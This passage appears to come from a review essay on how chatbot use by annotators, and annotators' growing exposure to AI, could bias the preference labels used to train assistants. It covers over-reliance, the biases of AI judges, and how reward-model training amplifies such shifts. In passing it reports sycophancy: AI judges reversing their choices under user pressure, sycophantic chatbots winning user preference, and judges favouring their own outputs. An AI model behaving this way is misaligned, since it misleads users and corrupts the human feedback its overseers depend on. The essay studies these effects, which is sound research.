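Vendors and labs often use agreement between annotators to check quality, and a label copied from an AI model can pass that check more easily than the worker's own. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, and OpenAI's model o3 rated the same responses. The model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an individual worker's agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. A worker who had secretly copied o3's ratings would therefore have looked unusually reliable. The copied ratings might also have been better, because the researchers tended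 to side with o3 when they examined its disagreements with the workers.

### Help with checking facts

Unlike tagging, fact-checking has an answer key. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked Prolific workers whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences. Individual workers without help matched the fact-checkers' majority verdict 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker, built from Google's Gemini model and able to search the web, matched it 87.7% of the time.

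The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict among the rest and used the share of outputs that gave it as the AI's confidence. This confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and the AI was right on only 60.5% of them. A majority vote of unaided workers was right on 71.3%, so people could still improve on the AI's verdicts for these sentences.

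To find out what help these people needed, the researchers divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output, such as its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The table compares three groups on the 280 hard sentences.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
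|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than people without help when it was wrong, which is over-reliance. Nobody can observe how a particular worker would have judged a sentence without the AI, but the unaided group shows how such workers judged it on average.

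Verdicts shown with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone may do some harm too. Workers who saw one were somewhat less accurate than the unaided group when the AI was wrong, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Search results and evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Some workers saw two opposing write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, perhaps because there was so much to read.

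The researchers warned workers in the instructions that the assistant made mistakes, and beside each verdict that it could be incorrect. In a further test, they offered double hourly pay to workers who got at least 80% of their ratings right. The offer made unaided workers more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. An annotator who asks an ordinary chatbot which answer is better will usually get a verdict with reasons, which is close to the form of help that harmed workers' ratings most in this study.

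Jain and colleagues then divided the sentences between the AI and workers. They accepted the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and about 92% of these verdicts were right. The other 280 sentences went to workers who saw the search results and evidence, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for workers without help. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. Some workers had also taken part in the earlier rounds, and practice may have contributed to their accuracy.

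Evidence from the AI helped less as workers gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were working alone. A likely reason is that skilled annotators are right more often on their own, so an AI's correct verdicts fix fewer errors and its wrong verdicts can introduce more. Contractors who rate responses for months are probably more like these practised workers than like beginners, so a vendor that tests an assistant on new recruits may overestimate its benefit.

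### When the chatbot makes the choice

An annotator who lets a chatbot choose the better of two responses is using it as an AI judge. Researchers test AI judges by changing something that should not affect the choice and counting how many choices change.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave such tests to five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A model may change its verdict when given the same prompt twice, so they subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition. They told the models to ignore the order and length of the answers, an instruction that an annotator in a hurry might not think to include.

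Position bias has almost disappeared in the 2026 models. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same comparison did, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older models. Position bias used to affect preference labels considerably. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI verdicts matched human preference labels 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. Shuffling the answers on the labelling screen limits the damage from even a strong position bias, because the errors then fall on both kinds of answer about equally. A bias about length or style always favours the same kind of answer, so shuffling can't remove it.

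Response length still affects judgments, but the effect depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, while all five 2026 models penalised them, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. The models in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which judged responses to prompts that included images, were more sensitive to length than to position, and some strongly favoured longer responses. Delegated labels therefore may not favour long answers, even though older research might lead people to expect it. The direction of the bias could also change partway through a project if annotators switched to a newer chatbot.

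Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 AI judges were no less sensitive than the older ones to answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or to answers with an invented reference added. These results are harder to interpret as bias, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and it may be right to penalize a fake reference.

AI judges may also favour text written by AI. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) asked models to choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the advertisement written by GPT-4 almost 90% of the time, whereas human research assistants chose it 28% of the time. The gap was much smaller for scientific abstracts, 77% against 60%, and GPT-4 may simply have written good abstracts.

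Those models are now old, but newer work shows the same pattern. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated feedback written by a language model higher than people did, and rated feedback written by teaching assistants lower than people did. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to score their own responses higher than those of other models. None of this shows how the most recent chatbots would behave, because Lukassen and colleagues did not test for this bias.

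Both answers in a preference comparison usually come from models, so a chatbot's general bias toward AI-written text would affect the label only when a person wrote one of them. A chatbot's bias toward its own writing could affect labels more often. If a lab asks annotators to compare its new model with a competitor's, and many of them secretly consult the competitor's chatbot, the labels might favour the competitor's answers. The lab would then train its own model to resemble those answers.

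Having annotators use different chatbots would probably help less than one would hope. Besides the seven language models, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The two kinds of judge changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A strong overlap is not surprising, since some of the typed models are built on language models, but it suggests that different judges often go wrong on the same pairs and that adding more judges would not average out these errors.

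A chatbot may also repeat an annotator's opinion back to her. *Aligning to Illusions* tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 by having each one choose between two responses, then explicitly pressuring it to change its choice. The typical model switched about 91% of the time. An annotator who tells a chatbot her choice and asks it to confirm could easily get agreement and mistake it for a second opinion. Her label would still be her own, but she would be more confident in it than she should be.

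### Where there is no right answer

The same AI can be reliable on facts but unreliable at predicting how people judge quality. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three recent models and three human annotators assessed texts about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The models matched people on 96–98% of the labels that recorded only whether something occurred. On ratings of how comprehensive a text was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33), partly because an average of three people who barely agree is unreliable. Still, the models agreed more with each other than with the people they were supposed to stand in for.

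Delegating these judgements to the models would therefore have made the labels look much more consistent. AI help that makes annotators agree about a fact may remove mistakes, since some of them must have been wrong, but their disagreements about taste are part of what the lab is paying to learn. In the sleep example, a chatbot that persuaded everyone to choose the structured answer would hide that 40% of people preferred the short one.

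Jain and colleagues could measure over-reliance because they knew which sentences were false, but matters of taste have no correct answers to check against. An annotator may not have a firm preference for a chatbot to override. Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of research showing that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. For an undecided annotator, a chatbot's recommendation may be the strongest cue available.

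People are open to influence in preference tasks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 Prolific workers compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. After a swap on a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one worker praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

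The swap deceives annotators about a choice they have already made, so it doesn't measure how many would follow a chatbot's advice before choosing. Some annotators may also have noticed something odd and said nothing, and others may have cared little about either response. But the result casts doubt on whether annotators would reliably resist a suggestion that conflicted with their own preference. It also means that a sensible written rationale is weak evidence that the annotator made the choice herself.

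### Experiments on preference labels

No published experiment appears to have compared the labels of preference annotators who see an AI's choice between two responses with the labels of those who don't. Researchers could measure the AI's influence without an answer key by recommending one response to half of the annotators and the other response to the rest, then comparing the two groups' choices. The tagging and fact-checking results suggest that the choices would differ, but we don't know by how much.

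The closest experiment gave annotators help without a recommendation. For *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a labelling screen on which a language model breaks each response into short claims. The screen shows claims less relevant to the conversation in paler text and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. In the sleep example, an annotator would see at once that both answers recommend a regular bedtime but only one mentions seeing a clinician.

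The researchers asked 160 Prolific workers to judge which of two responses was more helpful. Each worker made five comparisons on this screen and five on an ordinary one. Their choices matched existing human labels 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded workers who were completely certain of their answers. Comparisons with the claims took 18 seconds longer on average.

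The existing labels came from a public dataset collected by Anthropic and are an unreliable standard for judging accuracy. The workers in *Aligning to Illusions* matched labels from the same dataset only 56.1% of the time. Closer agreement with these labels could mean that workers using the screen read more carefully, or that it drew their attention to the features earlier annotators had noticed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that selects what to highlight could introduce its own bias. They also consider the screen poorly suited to judging the tone or style of a whole response. One worker similarly warned that analysing separate claims could mislead anyone who didn't also read the full text.

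At least one developer has openly allowed AI help with preference labels. For the *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators use search engines and AI assistants. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and were told to have a language model run any code. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model and had to make the final judgement themselves.

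To compare three ways of working, the researchers trained a reward model on the labels from each and averaged its scores on a set of standard tests. The starting score was 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw a language model's notes on what a good response should contain, and by 3.2 points when they worked under the full rules, with outside tools. In a separate comparison, selecting the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points, while using human annotators added 2.3.

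The gain of 3.2 points suggests that open, limited AI help can produce more useful labels, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI, because the annotators also had search engines and more detailed instructions. Several of the tests also reward correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where outside tools should help most. The scores don't measure whether the labels still reflected the annotators' own tastes. Liu and colleagues still describe the work as "human annotation", so even a dataset described in good faith as human may contain judgements made with a chatbot's help.

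## Does past AI use change which responses people rate highly?

It may, but no published experiment appears to have tested the question directly. A direct test would have some people use AI heavily for months and others very little, then ask both groups to compare the same pairs of responses without AI tools. Researchers have so far measured related reactions, such as how much people enjoy a chatbot after a month of talking to it, or how well they can tell that a chatbot wrote an article. Some of these reactions change with exposure, but not all in the same direction. When one team returned to the same people after two years of growing AI use, most stood by the preferences they had stated at the start.

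### How exposure could change an annotator's taste

People tend to like things more after seeing them several times. The psychologist Robert Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect in 1968. In his experiments, people saw nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some once and others up to 25 times, and rated the ones they had seen most often more favourably. If the effect extends to the style of a chatbot's answers, an annotator who reads headings and bullet points every day should come to prefer answers that use them.

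Repetition can also reduce liking. A 2017 meta-analysis of mere exposure experiments by Montoya and colleagues found that liking tends to rise over the early repetitions and then fall. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had explained such a pattern by proposing that repetition first removes the discomfort of something unfamiliar and then causes boredom. On this account, an annotator who had seen enough structured answers would start to like them less. It is unclear whether heavy AI users have reached that point, because the experiments mostly repeated simple items, whereas a daily user reads thousands of answers that share a style but differ in content. If liking peaks among moderate users, a comparison of the heaviest and lightest users might find no difference.

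Someone who uses a strong model every day may also start to judge other answers against that model's. The one-sentence answer about sleep would have looked impressive from an early chatbot, but a regular user in 2026 may expect advice that considers her age, medication and what she has already tried. She would then rate most weaker answers lower than a newcomer would and, when comparing two answers, favour the one closer to what she is used to.

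Frequent use could also teach an annotator where chatbots go wrong. After a chatbot has invented a reference for her, she may check references before believing them, and she may learn to recognise an opening paragraph that only repeats the question. She should then rate accurate answers with less padding more highly, unless relying on chatbots has made her worse at checking facts.

Unlike ordinary users, annotators also work under project guidelines. Someone who spends six months on a project whose guidelines penalise long answers may go on penalising them on the next project, where the guidelines don't mention length. The direction of the change would depend on what the earlier client wanted. Practice evidently made the fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues more accurate, but Lambert lists it as an open question whether practice changes what annotators like.

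Some of these changes would alter how an annotator feels about AI answers without altering her labels. A label depends only on the gap between two scores, so a change that raises or lowers both equally has no effect on it. Suppose she scores the structured answer 1.4 and the short one 1.0. If a year of using good chatbots makes her harder to please and both scores fall by half a point, she still chooses the structured answer about 60% of the time. But if she has only grown tired of bullet points, the structured answer alone loses half a point. The gap becomes −0.1, and she chooses that answer slightly less than half the time. So a finding that heavy users enjoy or trust AI text more doesn't show that they would label pairs of AI responses differently.

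### A month with one chatbot

The best evidence on how people's liking for a chatbot changes with repeated use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults through Prolific and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Meta's Llama 3.1, but the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold versions were formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five settings, so differences between the groups come from the chatbot's style.

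After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, which over 19 sessions adds up to about 7 points, the full change in the gap. Participants seem to have tired of the warm style and grown used to the cold one at about the same rate.

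Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were almost the same for the warm and cold versions, and the difference did not change detectably over the month. Preference projects often ask which response is more helpful, and annotators who have come to enjoy a style less may still answer that question the same way. Asking which response they prefer would be more likely to reveal the change. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or UK politics, and helpfulness ratings did decline with repetition in the emotional conversations, relative to the political ones.

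Kirk and colleagues also ran a study in which 1,506 other people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so differences between the two studies can't be confidently attributed to the amount of use. The comparison between warm and cold versions within the month-long study doesn't have this problem. Its main limitation is that the study added only about two or three hours of conversation to participants' own use of AI.

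When the researchers sorted participants by their individual trends over the month, 23% had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Participants also became sadder over the month when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version were about 6 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. Among participants who had only a single session, the researchers found no such effect a month later. How often an annotator uses AI is therefore an uncertain guide to how much she likes its style.

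These ratings differ from preference labels because each participant judged a single chatbot they had come to know, rather than choosing between a warm reply and a cold one. If participants had made that choice at the end of the month, many might still have picked the warm reply, since the warm versions were rated higher even in the twentieth session. The result makes it plausible that exposure would reduce a preference for warmth, but it doesn't suggest that it would reverse one.

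Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single sessions, which developers commonly use in training, overstate how much people will keep liking relationship-seeking behaviour. If so, labs could benefit from annotators with a lot of experience with such chatbots, because someone who has used a warm chatbot for a month may predict a regular user's long-term opinion better than someone using it for the first time.

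### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

Exposure to AI can also affect whether people would rather talk to a chatbot or a person. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation, and afterwards asked which they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1% chose a chatbot, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

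A five-minute conversation was evidently enough to affect the choice, but talking to a stranger seems to have changed more people's preferences than talking to a chatbot did. The counts for each group show that about 68% of the people who talked to a chatbot had already wanted one, so their share rose by only two or three points. Among those who talked to a person, the share who wanted a chatbot fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These changes are approximate because the wording of the question differed a little between the two occasions.

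In a study by Shi and colleagues with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants answered separately about AI and humans, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The study had no group without ChatGPT, so the overall rise could have had other causes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of conversation, which makes the comparison between topics more informative.

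| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI for personal issues, before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A month of daily conversation about non-personal topics left this preference practically unchanged. The exact effect sizes deserve some caution because the groups differed at the start, although the researchers adjusted for that, and the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. But the pattern suggests that hours of use are too crude a measure of exposure. Two annotators who spent equally long with ChatGPT may have developed different attitudes because one asked it about her marriage and the other asked it to fix spreadsheets.

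The same work suggests how attitudes to AI might affect ratings. In the five-minute experiments, participants who talked to a chatbot found the conversation more empathetic and enjoyable if they had wanted a chatbot than if they had wanted a person. But when a language model scored the chatbot's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups. Participants seem to have judged similar messages differently depending on what they had hoped for.

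If exposure makes people more favourable to AI, it could also make them rate AI responses more highly. But like a chatbot's bias towards AI text, this would affect a label only when a person wrote one of the two responses. Annotators would also have to know or be able to guess which one.

### Getting used to agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and affirm their views, is a better test case for preference labels because one response in a pair can easily be more sycophantic than the other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

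Participants were generally more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask their chatbot. This difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, while their other ratings of the conversations stayed level or fell slightly. People in this study did not tire of agreement, unlike Kirk and colleagues' participants, who had tired of warmth.

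The study also found that after three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were a little less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The researchers' analysis suggests that participants were comparing how well the chatbot and the people around them understood them, so the chatbot may have raised their standard for other people. The difference is small. It also concerns conversations with people, so it doesn't show whether someone used to a very agreeable chatbot would find a blunter one less satisfying.

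In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 new participants had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and said which they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This task is much closer to preference labelling than rating one's own chatbot is. But the researchers did not offer the same choice to the people who had just spent three weeks with a single style, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who are used to agreement come to want more of it.

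### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the main source on changes over a longer period. It builds on PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. The researchers brought 530 of them back in September 2025.

The share of these participants who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. About three-quarters used them more often than before. Yet when shown what they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Nearly half edited the text, but their edits averaged only about 120 characters.

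The researchers also used a language model to pick out the topics in the statements, and sorted these into 20 themes. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Growing experience with AI may have caused this increase. But participants revised their statements at the end of an experiment about personalisation, which could have put the idea in their minds.

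*PRISM-X* reports the growth in AI use and the changes in preferences separately, and its main analysis doesn't test whether the people whose use grew most also changed their preferences most. However, about 403 of the 530 participants had increased their use, and only 42 of the 530 did not agree that the statement they wrote in 2023 still held. Even if all 42 were in the group whose use had grown, about 90% of that group still agreed with their statements.

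This is fairly strong evidence that heavier use did not overturn people's broad wishes for AI, but weaker evidence about its effect on labels. Most of the statements concern qualities such as honesty, politeness and freedom from bias, and an annotator can still want all of these after she stops preferring responses with bullet points. Asking people to confirm their own words also encourages them to say yes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, most participants accepted and explained choices they had not made.

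Participants' choices also provide indirect evidence. The researchers trained a small Llama model further on everyone's ratings from 2023, and made a second version that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Returning participants then wrote a prompt and, without knowing which model wrote which response, chose among responses from these two versions, the original model, and a model given a written description of the user. They chose the personally adapted version 31.8% of the time, the version trained only on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the model given a description 17.7%.

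Ratings from 2023 still helped to predict what people would choose in 2025, after most of them had begun using AI more often. This was partly because the models trained on the old ratings wrote longer responses, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a response by about 60%. Their responses were also more specific and more sycophantic, and participants rated responses with these qualities more highly. Two years of growing exposure to AI had evidently not made participants dislike them. But the opening responses averaged only around 300 characters, so the experiment can't show whether people had tired of long, heavily formatted answers.

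Old ratings can remain useful even if tastes have changed. Ratings from 2025 might have produced a model that participants liked more, and the experiment did not have anyone judge a pair from 2023 again. Even if it had, a few changed answers after two years wouldn't show that tastes had changed, because people's choices are often inconsistent within minutes. Participants both rated and ranked the four conversations in each round, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. To detect a change in taste, researchers would need many repeated pairs and an estimate of how often people change their minds over a day or two.

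### Recognising AI writing

Some frequent AI users become very good at recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine annotators through Upwork and showed them 60 short non-fiction articles. Thirty came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o had written the other thirty to match them in topic and length. The annotators had to say whether a person or an AI had written each article, and explain why.

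The researchers first asked five people to tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. Four either did not use language models or did not use them for writing, and they did about as well as chance. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about half of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who did about equally well. The five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Over five rounds covering 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

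The contrast is striking, but it comes from nine people. The frequent users also had experience with tasks such as editing and copywriting, which may have helped them notice more in a text regardless of their AI use. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so they can't separate its effect from that of this experience.

The skill also depended on the model. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those it produced when prompted to write more like a human. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, missed a fifth of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in a set that included articles by Claude. If recognition affects labels, its effect may therefore weaken when annotators judge a new model whose writing style they haven't learned.

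In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), however, participants reported how often they used language models before trying to tell AI texts from human ones, and frequency of use did not significantly predict success in either of the study's two groups. This finding may be compatible with Russell and colleagues' result, because their poor detectors included people who used language models for tasks other than writing. Perhaps only close work with AI prose teaches people to recognise it, in which case a question about frequency alone would miss the relevant exposure.

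The frequent users often cited overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings as signs of AI writing. When both responses are AI-written, these signs may affect ratings more than the judgement that the text came from an AI. An annotator who notices them could mark down whichever response has more of them, or she might not mind them.

### Readers who notice, and mind

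Some experienced readers do mind AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), professionally trained writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained at leading American creative writing programmes, and the other 516 were college-educated people from Prolific.

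Of these studies, this one is the closest to preference labelling, because readers made a blind choice between two texts. When the AI models worked from a prompt alone, the reported odds imply that trained readers considered the AI passage better written about 27% of the time. General readers judging the same texts preferred the AI passage about 57% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, the AI passage's score minus the human passage's score would be about −1.0 for trained readers and 0.3 for general readers.

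A recognisable AI style seems to account for part of the difference. The more strongly a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, and clichés explained about a sixth of this link. General readers did not penalise such passages. The researchers then trained an AI model on an author's complete works, and the detector identified only 3% of the resulting passages as AI-written. Trained readers preferred the AI passage for writing quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. The trained readers had therefore not been objecting to AI writing in general.

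Trained readers also agreed with one another much more. Their agreement on the quality of the first set of passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training may have given them shared standards. If so, annotators who have worked for months under the same guidelines might also develop a common taste and take it to their next project, though this experiment doesn't test that.

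The two groups differed in their training as writers, and the comparison doesn't show how much either had used AI. People who choose to study creative writing probably have different tastes to begin with. The trained readers had also written the human passages, although none judged their own. The results show that experienced and inexperienced readers can make very different choices between the same texts, but not that AI use would produce the same difference.

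No study has followed the same people to test whether heavy AI use teaches them to recognise an AI style and whether they then mark it down. Combining this study with Russell and colleagues' does not establish this, because the trained writers may have disliked clichés from reading a lot of good fiction, without having read much AI text.

There is weak evidence that people turn away from AI style in their own writing. Doshi and Li (*Writing in Symbiosis*, 2025) examined messages on the chat platform Discord and computer science papers from 2021 to 2024. They measured how much easier a text was to predict for a recent language model than for one trained only on writing from before 2022. By mid-2023, this measure had risen by 23% in the messages and 15% in the papers. It later fell by 18% and 12% from its peak, which would put both nearly back where they started.

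Doshi and Li interpret the fall as deliberate avoidance of an AI style that had gained a bad reputation. But people may also have pasted in less raw chatbot text, or used newer chatbots that wrote differently. Even writers who did avoid the style may not have been bored with it, since they could like it and still fear that a reviewer would think a chatbot wrote their paper. Individuals also differed from the average. Of 2,100 Discord users, the researchers placed 18% in a group whose writing had moved towards the AI pattern and 21% in a group that had resisted it or moved away.

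Frequent AI users sometimes react more favourably to AI text. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of how people perceive AI writing tools, found that daily users of such tools were more comfortable than less frequent users reading text while the AI generated it. Daily and weekly users also trusted the text more than people who had rarely or never used such tools. But past use explained less than 1% of the variation in trust, and the finding about comfort came from an analysis the researchers added afterwards. Participants did not have to choose between two texts for either measure.

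Such a comparison also can't show that using AI caused the comfort or the trust, because people who find AI text pleasant to read have more reason to use it every day. The same problem would arise if a lab found that its heavy users preferred structured answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that heavy users are also more likely to use AI during the task, so researchers who don't check for this could mistake a chatbot's choices for a taste that its users have acquired.

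## How much could a shift in annotators' taste change the trained model?

In theory, a shift of a few percentage points in the labels could lead to a much larger change in what the assistant writes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk modeled how a shift passes from the labels to the reward model and then to the assistant. They developed the model for annotators under stress, so applying it to AI exposure is an extension. But the mathematics does not depend on the cause of the shift, and they note that it covers any preference signal with a systematic bias.

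### From the labels to the scores

Suppose annotators with little exposure to AI choose the structured answer about sleep half of the time. A fraction f of the labels comes from exposed annotators, whose probability of choosing it is higher by δ (delta). The average over all labels is then:

average = (1 − f) × 0.50 + f × (0.50 + δ) = 0.50 + f × δ

If f is 0.6 and δ is 0.05, exposed annotators choose the structured answer 55% of the time, and the average across all annotators is 53%. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that average more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. A thousand independent labels would put the estimate within about three points of 53%, and a million would put it within a tenth of a point.

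The reward model turns this average into a score gap, d, which is zero at 50% and ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, at 53%. This gap is small for one pair of answers, but if the same shift recurs whenever one answer is structured and the other is not, the reward model can learn to add about 0.12 to the score of structured answers on every prompt.

The same calculation applies to AI use during the task. If nobody's taste has changed but annotators delegate one label in ten to a chatbot that picks the structured answer 80% of the time, f is 0.1, δ is 0.30, and the average is again 53%. Exposure might shift many annotators slightly and delegation might change a few labels a lot, but the reward model would learn the same bonus from either.

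### What the penalty does

The penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point grows when the assistant often writes responses that the starting model would rarely have written. Its strength, λ (lambda), sets how much extra score is needed to justify a given amount of drift. At a strength of 0.1, every 0.1 of extra score justifies multiplying the odds of one response over another by e, or about 2.7. For an assistant that reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the shift in the labels changes the odds as follows:

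odds multiplier = e^(change in d / λ)

With a change of 0.12 and a strength of 0.1, this is e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the assistant would otherwise have written structured and short answers equally often, it now writes 3.3 structured answers for each short one. The three-point shift in the labels has therefore raised the share of structured answers by 27 points, from 50% to 77%.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that training barely changes the model when the penalty is strong, but concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses when the penalty is weak. The table gives the share of structured answers for several penalties and sizes of shift, with f fixed at 0.6.

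| Shift among exposed annotators (δ) | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| 5 points | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 10 points | 62% | 92% | 99% |

No single value of the penalty is standard. Lambert reports a fixed value of 0.05 in open-instruct, a public code base for this kind of training, and no penalty in the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The formula does not work with a penalty of zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the ideal solution is then degenerate, because the assistant would give only its top-scoring response. Real training does not go that far, and Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty. The effect of a given penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect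 as halving the penalty.

Training amplifies ordinary preferences in the same way. If 60% of annotators prefer the structured answer before any shift in taste, the ideal assistant at a penalty of 0.1 writes it 98% of the time. A shift to 63% raises this to 99.5%, which users would hardly notice. An exposure effect would therefore matter most on questions of style where other annotators are almost evenly divided.

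### Random mistakes and opposite tastes

Random errors differ because they favour neither answer, so they would leave the average in this example at 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better response, where chance is 50%. A model scored about 80% when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 76% when half were.

A developer who knows how often annotators record the wrong choice by accident can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels during training. The formula works because these accidents are equally likely whichever answer the annotator meant to choose. A shared change of taste favours one answer, so the correction doesn't apply.

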